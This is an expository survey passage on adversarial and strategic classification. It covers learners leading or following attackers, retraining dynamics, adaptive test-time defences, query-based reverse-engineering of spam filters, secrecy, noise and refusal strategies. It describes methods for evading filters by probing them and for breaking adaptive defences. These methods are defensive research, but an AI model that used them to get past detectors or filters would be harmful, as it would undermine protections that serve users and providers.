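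A proactive learner uses the trial-and-error method that Dong and colleagues adapted. After each change to the weights, it waits for a period, called an epoch, while people adjust. If its loss after they adjust is a convex function of the weights and the epochs are long enough, its average loss approaches its loss in the Stackelberg equilibrium where it leads. The epochs can have a fixed length if people improve steadily and start each epoch from where they ended the last. If they started afresh every time, the extra loss would grow in proportion to the number of epochs. The theorem does not cover people who try to mislead the learner. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) reports that a leader can gain from learning even when the follower is fully strategic.

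A reactive learner has an easier task because it only has to fit the current data, not estimate how people would respond to a different classifier. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the attackers lead, as first the learner's updates per epoch and then the number of epochs grow without limit. This requires the attackers to learn how the classifier reacts to them. Unlike the theorem for proactive learners, this result doesn't include a rate of convergence.

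### What a learner gains by following

In a zero-sum game, the min-max inequality favors moving second. As the comparison of min-max and max-min problems showed, the learner's loss is never higher when it moves second than when it moves first, and it is lower if the game has no Nash equilibrium. The provider who could run only one of two filters was an extreme case.

Version B of the threshold example, where only bad cases can raise their scores, gives less extreme numbers. A learner who leads with a fixed rule has an error of at least 20 per cent. Suppose instead the learner refits every two hours, while attackers respond once a week to the rule they see. The bad cases between 3 and 5 move to exactly 5. The learner accepts them for two hours, then finds that everyone at 5 is bad and rejects them for the other 166 hours of the week. Its average error is about 0.2 per cent.

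Attackers who foresee this will not cluster. Suppose that one attacker controls all the bad cases and wants the largest total profit. The attacker can hide them among the good cases, but the learner will reject any score where bad cases outnumber good ones. (Assume that it accepts when the numbers are equal.) The most profitable way to get all the bad cases between 5 − a and 5 accepted is to raise each of them by a, which spreads them evenly between 5 and 5 + a. Each accepted case yields a profit of 2 − a, so the total is proportional to a(2 − a), which is largest when a = 1. The bad cases between 4 and 5 are then accepted, and the learner's error is 10 per cent.

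By moving second, the learner halved its error, even though the attacker predicted its reaction perfectly. The attacker also made half the total profit it would make against a fixed threshold of 5, so in this game each side would rather move second.

Zrnic and colleagues found that in other games both sides prefer the attackers to lead. Their first example is linear regression, where the learner predicts a number and people want the prediction to be high. They can move their features by up to a distance B for free. Consider a single feature whose true weight is 1. If everyone raises it by m and the learner gives it weight w, predictions rise by mw, and the learner's loss, beyond unavoidable noise, is

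½(1 − w)² + ½(mw)².

When people exaggerate a feature by m, the learner's best weight on it is w = 1 / (1 + m²), which falls as m grows. If the learner leads, people always move the full distance B, so the learner sets w = 1 / (1 + B²). If people lead, they gain m / (1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1, so they stop there even if B is larger.

| Furthest people can move | Learner's loss if it leads | Learner's loss if people lead | People's gain if the learner leads | People's gain if they lead |
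|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Both sides benefit because people hold back so that the learner keeps giving the feature weight. Such restraint is plausible for a group that acts together, as the drivers did, but less so for thousands of separate applicants, since any one of them could shift the feature the full distance and barely affect the next model. The example also depends on the regression having no constant term. With a constant term, the learner could subtract the shared exaggeration from every prediction, and only unavoidable noise would contribute to its loss, whichever side led.

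The second example is logistic regression, where only the attackers (the bad cases) can move, and they want a high score. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, for any starting population, neither side does worse when the attackers lead than when the learner leads. For the learner, this follows from the min-max inequality, because for any given classifier the move that raises the attackers' scores most also hurts the learner most.

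They then simulated 100 cases with one feature, which averaged 2 for good cases and −2 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs, and the faster player updated 200 times per epoch. When bad cases could move by up to 2, both sides had clearly lower losses with the attackers leading if good cases made up 10 or 50 per cent of the population. The order made no difference in the long run if good cases made up 90 per cent or bad cases could move by only 1. A second simulation used two features and replaced the limit on moves with a penalty for moving. Both sides again did better with the attackers leading, but the advantage shrank when the penalty was 20 times as large, and it vanished when, in addition, 90 per cent of cases were good.

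These classifiers also had no constant term, so in the one-feature simulation the learner could not shift its threshold from zero. In Version A, where everyone can move, the learner recovers perfect accuracy while leading by raising its threshold. The simulations therefore show that following can help both sides, but not that it would help a learner that can choose its threshold.

Zrnic and colleagues also assume that attackers keep to a fixed pace, which the learner can measure. If attackers can choose their pace, the players first compete over who leads. When both want to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other, and Zrnic and colleagues remark that this might prevent any interaction. In Version B, where both want to follow, the players would race to update faster.

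### Where repeated retraining ends

Companies often retrain without any theory of who leads. They fit a model, deploy it, collect new data and fit it again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this process for any prediction that changes the data it is later judged on, which includes strategic classification. Their learner repeatedly sets

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_now),

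where D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the learner deploys model θ. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the learner's side of the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads.

Retraining in Version A stops short of the best threshold. The learner starts with a threshold of 5, and everyone between 3 and 5 moves up to 5. They are all bad, so the learner raises the threshold just enough to exclude them. People move up again, and the process repeats. At a threshold t, the bad cases among those who have moved span 7 − t points, and the good ones span t − 5. The learner keeps raising the threshold while most of them are bad, so it stops at 6, with an error of 10 per cent, although a threshold of 7 would make no mistakes. At 6, the learner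 sees as many good cases as bad ones at the threshold, and it can't tell from the current data that most of the bad ones would give up if the threshold were higher.

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining settles:

- The loss function curves upward everywhere by at least γ (strong convexity).
- Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
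- Changing the model by a distance d moves the data by at most εd on average.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two possible models by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, retraining approaches a single stable model. If it is ½, ten retrainings reduce the distance to that model by a factor of about a thousand.

All three conditions matter. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting ½ would be best. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filters alternated for a similar reason. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives no guarantee that retraining converges if any one of the conditions fails.

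The conditions can be quite strict. Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining on data about 18,357 borrowers, who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. With the paper's constants, the guarantee holds only if ε is below about 0.021, which means that changing the model's weights by one unit must move a borrower's features by no more than about 2 per cent of a standard deviation. Of the values they tested, only 0.01 met this condition.

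If people respond weakly enough, the stable model is also close to optimal. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic construct an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. That model's loss can exceed the lowest possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount, so a learner can't conclude that its model is good because it has stopped changing.

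The outcome of retraining can also depend on whether people foresee it. In the linear regression example with B = 2, people who react only to the current model always move the full distance. Retraining then settles at a weight of 1/5 and a loss of 0.40, the same as the learner would get by leading. The lower loss of 0.25 requires people to know that the learner will retrain and to move less because of it.

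### Classifiers that change while in use

Retraining every few hours still leaves the classifier fixed between updates. Goodfellow (2019) argues in *A Research Agenda* that this gives attackers too much time. He considers a very simple attack in which someone submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image repeatedly. If the classifier errs on 2 per cent of images, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake. Over 10,000 submissions, the classifier's error rate rises to 99.51 per cent.

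Better training hardly helps, because a classifier would have to misclassify only about one ordinary image in 10,000 to keep its error rate under this attack to 5 per cent. Randomising the classifier helps somewhat, but if it is wrong more often than right on even one input, the attacker can repeat that input and keep the error rate above 50 per cent. Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model, even a randomised one, is a "sitting duck", and that the model must keep changing after deployment.

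Goodfellow illustrates this with a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to classify any of them a second time. The attacker can no longer exploit a mistake by repeating it, so the error rate stays at or below the original 2 per cent. Goodfellow presents this as a toy example. Attackers could change the input slightly each time, and those who have their own copy of the model could prepare 10,000 different inputs that it misclassifies. He hopes for a model that changes so unpredictably that even an attacker who once knew it completely would soon lose track of it.

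Adapting quickly is more urgent when attackers can experiment safely. An attacker who tests a face-recognition gate by walking up to it in different pairs of patterned glasses risks arrest, whereas one trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload hundreds of candidates from anonymous accounts and needs only one to succeed.

Other researchers built classifiers that adapt to each input, either by "cleaning" the image before classifying it or by adjusting the network itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of them on CIFAR-10, using attacks designed with full knowledge of each defence. For each defence, the table shows the accuracy under attack that its inventors reported, the accuracy Croce and colleagues measured, and the accuracy of the same network without the defence.

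| What the defence does | Times slower | Reported | Re-measured | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the image's features settle into a stable state | 2 | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects signals inside the network (smaller attacks only) | 59 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Alters the image to undermine wrong verdicts | 46 | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first verdict | 8 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
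| Makes two versions of the image give matching verdicts | 518 | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleans the image using a learned objective | 4 | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Cleans the image using a detector of attacks | 40 | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Cleans the image by comparing it with others | 407 | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 176 | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

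Every reported figure was too high, and four of the defences made the network easier to attack. The largest real gain was from 0 to 33.7 per cent, but ordinary adversarial training does much better without the extra computation.

The original tests were misleading for several reasons. The fourth defence in the table only makes the network more confident in its existing classification, so it can't correct a mistake. It looked effective because it hid the information that common attacks use to search for mistakes. In other cases the researchers attacked the original network with AutoAttack and passed the results to the defended one. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so many of the supposed attacks were unaltered images.

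Recent papers are more careful about this. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects the internal representation of an image in the image-and-text model CLIP, includes two attacks designed with full access to the defence and reports how much they reduce accuracy. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) acknowledges that many earlier methods of cleaning images failed against stronger, adaptive attacks, and proposes a new cleaning method. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claims to attackers who prepare their images without access to the defence, and calls protection against attackers who know the defence an open challenge. These papers do not overturn the conclusion of Croce and colleagues, who still considered the approach promising.

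### Who really moves last

If the attacker knows how a network adapts to each image, the network and its procedure for adapting together form a larger fixed classifier. This classifier may be slower and harder to attack, but adapting after the attacker submits an image doesn't give the learner the last move, because any classifier receives an image before classifying it.

A learner that waits for a whole batch of inputs more plausibly moves last, because a batch can reveal patterns that no single input does, such as the cluster at 5 in Version B. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, prove that in some problems a learner can achieve useful robustness only by updating on the attacked inputs. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) adds that the number of examples such a learner needs grows linearly with the VC dimension, whereas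 the number needed by existing methods that produce a fixed classifier grows exponentially.

The practical gains were much smaller once attackers took the update into account. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied a defence called DENT, which adjusts part of the network to each batch. Its inventors had reported an improvement of more than 20 percentage points over adversarial training alone against AutoAttack. Chen, Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the updating procedure but not the random numbers it will use. This attacker simulates the update, collects several networks that it might produce, and searches for changes to the images that fool all of them. Against this attack, the improvement was less than 3 points.

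A learner that repeated adversarial training on each new batch, using random numbers drawn after the attacker had moved, held up better. Its robustness rose significantly against every attack tested. The attacker knew the procedure but couldn't predict the network it would produce. A stronger attack might still reduce this gain, as happened with DENT.

The two sides of this dispute mostly describe different attackers. Zrnic and colleagues' learner gains because attackers respond too slowly to its latest update, even if they can predict it. Goodfellow's ideal model would gain even against fast attackers, because they couldn't predict the update. If attackers can both predict updates and respond quickly, changing the classifier gives the learner no lasting advantage over choosing a good fixed rule. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) had already compared defenders who move first with defenders who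 move last. It called a defender who knows the attack "not very realistic" and used that case only to find the lowest error a defender could achieve.

### The price of fast updating

To refit a classifier every two hours, the learner needs the true classes of recent cases every two hours. If the true classes in Version B take three days to arrive, the weekly attackers get in for 72 of every 168 hours, and the average error rises from 0.2 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the true classes take a week to arrive, the learner loses its whole advantage over a fixed threshold.

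Methods such as DENT avoid this delay by using no labels. DENT adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, but without labels it cannot check whether those predictions are right. Goodfellow suggests instead requesting the true class when the model detects suspicious activity. This would need far fewer labels, but it depends on the model detecting the attack.

A changing classifier can also cause more false alarms. One that refuses repeated inputs would reject a legitimate newsletter as soon as a second subscriber received it. Goodfellow replies that frequent refusals are acceptable if they happen mainly during attacks, and that a spam filter can treat refused messages as spam, but he admits that the refusal rate for honest users could be significant. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses this problem with a learner that sees the test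 inputs before deciding which to refuse. It provably makes few errors and refuses few ordinary inputs, however the attacker chooses the rest. When Chen, Guo and colleagues tried a version of this method on photographs of traffic signs, it refused every picture after slight changes such as extra brightness, although the underlying network still classified them correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover such changes, which a real camera would produce routinely.

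Adapting also takes computing power. The defences that Croce and colleagues tested took between 2 and 518 times as long as the original network to classify an image. Chen, Guo and colleagues raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 41.06 to 53.53 per cent by retraining on each batch, but they warn that their method needs a lot of computation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) mentions an alternative that needs less, continual robust training, which prepares a model for new kinds of attack without rebuilding it each time. Goodfellow would also limit how many queries each user can make, so that attackers find weaknesses more slowly than updates remove them. The limit would hardly affect honest users, who seldom need many queries, but an attacker with many accounts could get round it.

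Finally, a learner that trains on whatever arrives lets attackers supply some of its training data. Goodfellow concedes that training updates often ruin a model. Engineers can test a frozen model thoroughly before deploying it, but they can't yet verify that every future update to a model that keeps training will be reliable. The order of the data can also matter. Chen, Wu and colleagues broke DENT completely by letting the attacker collect many inputs and choose which ones to send together. DENT limits the damage by returning to its original network before each batch, so a bad update can't affect later batches, but this also discards anything it could have learned from earlier attacks.

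## Whether hiding the classifier helps

A learner that can't keep changing its classifier might try to protect it by keeping it secret. In 2005, Lowd and Meek pointed out that attackers rarely have the perfect knowledge of the filter that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed. But an attacker can open a test account, send messages to it and see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek asked how many of these tests, called queries, an attacker needs to find a good disguise.

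### Getting past a filter by testing it

In Lowd and Meek's reverse-engineering problem, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker knows which features the filter might use and what each change would cost, and can submit any message. The goal is to find a message that passes and costs at most k times as much as the cheapest one that does, which doesn't require working out the whole filter. Lowd and Meek count a class of filters as vulnerable if the number of queries needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the number of features.

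Linear classifiers are vulnerable in this sense. Suppose first that the features are numbers. The attacker changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the message that passed. When the verdict flips, the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary, then measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the verdict. From these distances, the attacker can work out the relative weights. If the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the best disguise alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as they like.

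Spam filters often record only whether a word is present, which makes the attacker's search harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete. But an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible doesn't need to know this. The attacker starts from the legitimate message, counts each difference between it and the spam as a change, and undoes changes one at a time as long as the message still passes. The attacker also replaces pairs of changes with a single new change whenever the message would still pass. When neither step is possible any more, the message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes.

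Some secret rules are much harder to evade. If a filter let through only two messages, an attacker who knew one could find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages, though a filter that strict would be useless for email.

Lowd and Meek tried the word-by-word search on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could add or remove a word only if it was on a list. The table gives medians.

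| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Words changed | Cost above the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 |
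| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 |

In the worst case, the cost of the disguise was 50 per cent above the minimum, and the longest search took almost 6.5 million queries. These figures exclude 16 per cent of the runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent of those against maximum entropy, in which the attacker never found a word that changed the classification. Lowd and Meek think such an attacker would probably succeed by starting from a different pair of messages.

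Secrecy therefore meant that a typical disguise needed 10 to 17 per cent more changes and that the attacker had to send thousands of test messages first. That is little protection against a spammer, who can spread the tests over many accounts and then send the successful message to millions of people. It could be much more effective against card fraud, where each test may use up a stolen card. Lowd and Meek leave open what an attacker could learn just by watching, and whether knowledge of today's filter would help against a retrained one.

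Brückner and colleagues objected to models with a fully informed attacker because providers don't publish their filters. The Hotmail results suggest that secrecy protects a filter only while the filter is hard to test. Secrecy offers even less protection in Brückner and colleagues' own model. Their spammer knows every payoff, so if the game has only one equilibrium, the spammer can calculate the filter without seeing it.

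### When people guess the rule wrongly

Secrecy can also harm the learner. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people, such as loan applicants, who don't know the rule and estimate it from other people's results. This has happened in Germany, where a platform collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring formula.

The lender in their model uses a classifier designed for fully informed applicants but doesn't publish it. It hopes that applicants who estimate the rule well will behave almost as if they knew it. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

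error when people respond to their estimate − error when they respond to the real rule.

If the price is positive, the lender would do better to publish.

A small misjudgement of a secret threshold can greatly increase the learner's error. In Version A of the threshold example, everyone can raise their score by up to 2 points, and a learner with a published threshold of 7 makes no mistakes. If the threshold is secret and everyone believes it is 6.9, the good cases between 5 and 6.9 raise their scores to 6.9 and fail. Those between 6.9 and 7 stay where they are and also fail. The error is 20 per cent, although the real and imagined rules disagree about only 1 per cent of cases. If everyone believes the threshold is 7.1, only the good cases between 5 and 5.1 give up, and the error is 1 per cent.

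Ghalme and colleagues show that everyone whose verdict changes because of such a misjudgement would have been accepted under a published rule. Secrecy therefore adds a mistake for each good person affected and removes one for each bad person. It can't remove more mistakes than the published rule would have made, so the price of opacity is at least E − 2e, where E is the share of people whose verdict changes and e is the error under the published rule. Secrecy is certain to increase error when E is more than twice e. The price can also be negative, if most of the people affected are bad.

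In a simulation with one normally distributed feature, each person saw a sample of other people's features and the classifier's decisions about them. Hiding the classifier raised the error by about 50 percentage points when the samples were very small. It still raised the error by about 30 points when people saw 100 examples or more, even though their estimates of the rule were almost perfect. People changed their feature just enough to reach the boundary they had estimated, so even a tiny underestimate made them fail. They would do better if they aimed slightly past their estimate.

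Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. The applications were real, but the researchers simulated the applicants' responses and treated the site's own risk scores as the truth.

When applicants had few examples to learn from, keeping the rule secret led the lender to reject roughly half of the good applicants it would have accepted under a published rule. Applicants with few contacts on the site's social network had fewer examples, and others drew the wrong conclusions from theirs. One applicant would have got a loan on her true record. But because the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, she altered her record so much that the lender refused her too.

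These comparisons keep the classifier fixed, but a learner who could predict people's guesses would choose a different one. If people always guess 0.1 too low in Version A, a secret threshold of 5 makes no mistakes, because bad cases stop at 4.9 and good ones don't need to move. If they guess 0.1 too high, the same threshold lets in everyone above 3.1, for an error of 19 per cent. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a learner who knows how people's guesses depend on its rule can find a nearly optimal classifier from examples in the usual way. They think a secretive learner will seldom know this, because hiding the rule also leaves the learner unsure how people will respond.

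### Revealing part of the rule

A learner can also reveal part of its rule. A technology firm might tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, study a learner that can rule out some classifiers but not the one it uses. People start with shared beliefs about how likely each classifier is. They drop the ones the learner rules out, then make whatever change gives them the highest expected payoff.

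In one example from the paper, partial disclosure beats both silence and full disclosure. A bad applicant has a score of 0 and a good one has 0.4. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 for each point they add to their score. The real threshold is 0.5, but applicants think the threshold is 0.1 with probability 20 per cent, 0.5 with probability 10 per cent and 0.7 with probability 70 per cent.

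- If the learner reveals the threshold, the bad applicant pays 0.5 to reach it and gets in.
- If the learner says nothing, the bad applicant pays 0.7 to reach a score that is certain to be enough, and gets in.
- If the learner rules out only 0.7, the probability of 0.1 rises to two thirds. The bad applicant now expects 2/3 − 0.1 = 0.57 from moving to 0.1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from moving to 0.5, so they stop at 0.1 and fail.

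The good applicant gets in each time, so only partial disclosure avoids all mistakes.

In another example, keeping the threshold secret is enough. Scores run from 0 to 2, and good cases have at least 1.9. The best published threshold is 2, the highest possible score, but it still lets in everyone who starts above 1 and has an error of 45 per cent. Now suppose that people don't know the threshold and think it is 1.8 with probability 90 per cent and 2 with probability 10 per cent. Going from 1.8 to 2 adds only 0.1 to their chance of acceptance, so it is worthwhile only for people who already have more than 1.9. As a result, only the good cases get in.

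These examples depend on beliefs that happen to suit the learner. Cohen and colleagues also prove a result for any shared beliefs that give the real rule some probability, provided the rule is a threshold at least as strict as the true cutoff. Silence never lets in more bad cases than full disclosure does, and neither silence nor partial disclosure lets in more good ones. This is because nobody has more to gain from reaching the threshold than someone who knows exactly where it is. Secrecy therefore suits the learner when accepting bad cases is the main concern, and full disclosure when rejecting good ones is.

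If people are unsure enough, they may not move at all. If people in the running example think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range at least 2 points wide, their chances rise too slowly for anyone to gain by moving, as with the random rule for Version B. The random rule had an error of 5 per cent, but a learner with a secret threshold of 5 makes no mistakes in either version. However, secrecy works this well only while people remain unsure, and anyone who reapplied or compared results with other applicants could soon narrow the range.

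### Noise as a substitute for secrecy

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, find that a randomised classifier can discourage manipulation even when people know the rule. But they also prove that whenever such a classifier outperforms every fixed rule, the learner has a reason to abandon it. For instance, once nobody manipulates, a fixed threshold at the true cutoff would be more accurate.

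Their alternative is to add noise to the features. The learner applies a fixed, published rule to a noisy measurement of each person. People can change the quantity being measured but can't control the noise.

Suppose the measurement in Version B adds an error of up to 1 point in either direction, with all values equally likely, and the learner accepts measured scores of 5 or more. The chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 6, as it does under the random rule, so again nobody moves and the error is 5 per cent. But now the learner has no reason to change its rule, because people with measured scores above 5 are more likely to be good than bad.

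Noise would make the classifier worse in Version A, where a published threshold of 7 makes no mistakes if the scores are exact. Noise would also fail to help if people could repeat the measurement and submit only their best result.

Braverman and Garg give an example in which a fixed rule is more accurate with noisy features than with exact ones. They think it is easier to hold a learner to noisy features than to random verdicts, because policymakers can restrict the information it receives. Noise can also make a classifier fairer. In another example, two equally qualified groups face different costs of manipulation, and the most accurate single rule is less accurate for the minority, whether the minority's costs are higher or lower than the majority's. The right amount of noise makes the rule equally accurate for both groups and sometimes also raises overall accuracy.

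### Declining to answer near the boundary

A learner can also withhold information by declining to give a verdict, for example by sending a payment for manual review. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) asks which cases a learner should decline if it can decline only a fixed share of ordinary cases. The answer depends on whether the attacker already knows the classifier.

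In Gaikwad's example, a fraud filter gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, compares it with a threshold, and may decline 30 per cent of payments. It could choose these at random or choose the ones closest to the threshold. An attacker who knows how the filter works wants it to accept a payment very close to the threshold. Declining the closest payments stops this attacker, provided the declined zone covers every payment that would serve the attacker's purpose. Random declines stop only 30 per cent of attempts, so the attacker tries again.

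If the attacker is still looking for the threshold, declining near it is worse than declining at random, because the attacker can infer from a refusal that the threshold is close, while random refusals reveal nothing.

Gaikwad measures this by the number of queries an attacker needs to build a copy that disagrees with the classifier on at most a fraction ε of ordinary cases. The table leaves out constants and smaller factors, and d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers.

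| Cases the learner declines | Queries needed | Queries at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | d/ε | 100d |
| Those nearest the boundary | d log(1/ε) | about 4.6d |

If d is 10, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries against random refusals and 46 against refusals near the boundary. Gaikwad's full formula for random refusals also includes a factor of log(1/ε), which would raise the ratio of the two query counts from 22 to 100.

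This gap is a worst case. If the classifier is a single threshold, the attacker can find it by binary search using ordinary verdicts, so random refusals barely slow them down. Gaikwad notes that the gap also disappears for linear classifiers when the features follow a normal distribution or a similar one.

The proof of the slower rate also appears to assume that the attacker's queries resemble ordinary traffic. The proof relies on d rare inputs that the attacker must classify mostly correctly. An attacker who waits for these inputs to appear in ordinary traffic needs about d/ε queries. Gaikwad's model allows the attacker to submit any input, so the attacker could try all d directly.

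Combining the two rules doesn't help much. If the filter applies one of them at random to each payment, with equal probability, an attacker who knows the filter needs only about three attempts on average, and other attackers can still use the refusals to find the boundary.

Gaikwad's experiments support the general idea better than the exact rates. On seven datasets, some attackers received only verdicts, and others also received the nearest input on the other side of the boundary. Those given the extra input needed 5 to 200 times fewer queries to get within 2 per cent of the original classifier. But such an input reveals far more than a refusal does. In a separate test, attackers who knew the classifier always succeeded against random refusals and never against refusals near the boundary. That comparison was uneven, because the random rule refused 30 per cent of cases and the boundary rule,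 judging by its settings, refused about 90 per cent.

### When secrecy lowers the error

Secrecy lowers the error when only bad cases need to move and they can't test the rule. In Version B, a published threshold of 5 has an error of 20 per cent. If bad cases think the threshold is 4.9, they stop there and fail, so the error falls to zero. If they think it is 5.1, those between 3 and 3.1 give up, and the error falls to 19 per cent. The error can't rise because bad cases misjudge the threshold. Spam and card fraud resemble this version as long as honest senders and cardholders don't adapt to the filter.

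If attackers can easily test the rule, secrecy leaves the error almost unchanged. Ten queries are enough to locate a threshold between 0 and 10 to within 0.01. Attackers who aim for the top of the remaining range then overshoot by at most 0.01, so the error in Version B is still at least 19.9 per cent. Limiting queries per account may not prevent this. Gaikwad cites a February 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic said that three competitors had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude in order to copy its abilities.

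Secrecy raises the error when the learner has made its rule stricter because it expects good cases to adapt, but they don't know how. A learner in Version A could avoid this by lowering its secret threshold from 7 to 5, which produces no errors as long as nobody knows enough to move. But the error rises to 20 per cent if the threshold leaks, a risk that a learner with a published threshold of 7 doesn't face.

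## Whether a patient attacker can mislead a learning defender

A spammer knows what a delivered message earns and which disguises are ready. A provider that plays many rounds tries to infer both from the spammer's behaviour. The learning methods described earlier assume that people respond only to the current rule, but a spammer who expects to send mail for years might give up some profit now to teach the filter something false. In a zero-sum game, repetition erodes the attacker's advantage, but in other games it can let the attacker steer the learner.

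### A secret that loses its value with use

Aumann and Maschler worked out the zero-sum case in the 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents their standard example, which is easy to restate in terms of fraud.

A fraudster has stolen card details that work in only one channel, either in shops or online. The fraudster knows which, while the bank thinks the two equally likely. Each day the fraudster tries one channel and the bank inspects one, and neither sees the other's choice first. If the details work in the channel the fraudster tries and the bank inspects the other one, the fraudster gains 1 and the bank loses 1.

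| | Work in shops, bank inspects online | Work in shops, bank inspects shops | Work online, bank inspects online | Work online, bank inspects shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster tries shops | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraudster tries online | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single round, the fraudster should try the channel where the details work. The bank doesn't know which channel that is, so it inspects the wrong one half the time, and the fraudster's expected gain is 1/2. No strategy earns more, because a bank that chooses which channel to inspect by tossing a coin stops half of all attempts in either channel.

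Now suppose the game is repeated daily and the bank sees which channel the fraudster tried, but not whether the attempt succeeded. A fraudster who always tries the right channel reveals the secret on the first day. The bank then inspects that channel every day, so the fraudster earns nothing after the first day. The fraudster does better by ignoring the secret and tossing a coin each day to choose a channel. The details work in the chosen channel half the time, and the bank is inspecting elsewhere half the time, so the average gain is 1/4.

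To see why the fraudster can't do better in the long run, let p be the probability that the bank gives to "shops". If today's attempt doesn't depend on the secret, the bank can inspect shops with probability p. An attempt in shops then succeeds with probability p(1 − p), and so does an attempt online. This is never more than 1/4. The fraudster can earn more today by using the secret, but then the attempt shifts the bank's belief. Beliefs can shift only so much. The expected squares of all the daily changes in p add up to at most 1/4, however long the game lasts, so the fraudster must eventually behave almost as if there were no secret. Putting Renault's general bound into numbers for this game, the fraudster's average gain over T days is at most

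1/4 + 1/√T,

or 0.26 after 10,000 days.

This argument has a gap, because the bank can calculate p only if it knows how the fraudster uses the secret, and a fraudster might bluff. Renault closes the gap with a theorem of Blackwell's, which gives the bank a strategy that doesn't require this knowledge. In this example, the bank keeps two tallies. One counts the days when a fraudster with shop details would have succeeded, and the other does the same for online details. If one tally exceeds a quarter of all days, the bank inspects that channel. If both do, it chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the excesses. Both tallies then settle at a quarter of all days or less, whatever the fraudster does.

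An attacker sometimes does best by revealing part of the secret. In another of Renault's examples, the attacker earns nothing in the long run by using the secret openly or by ignoring it, but can earn 1 per round by revealing part of it. The attacker picks one action at the start and repeats it forever, choosing the action that suits the true situation with probability 3/4. This leaves the defender 75 per cent sure of the situation, and the attacker would earn less if the defender were either more certain or less certain. By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, the long-run value of the game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, where u(p) is what the attacker can earn per round without using the secret. For the fraudster, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so partial disclosure gains nothing.

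### Keeping the secret in a laboratory

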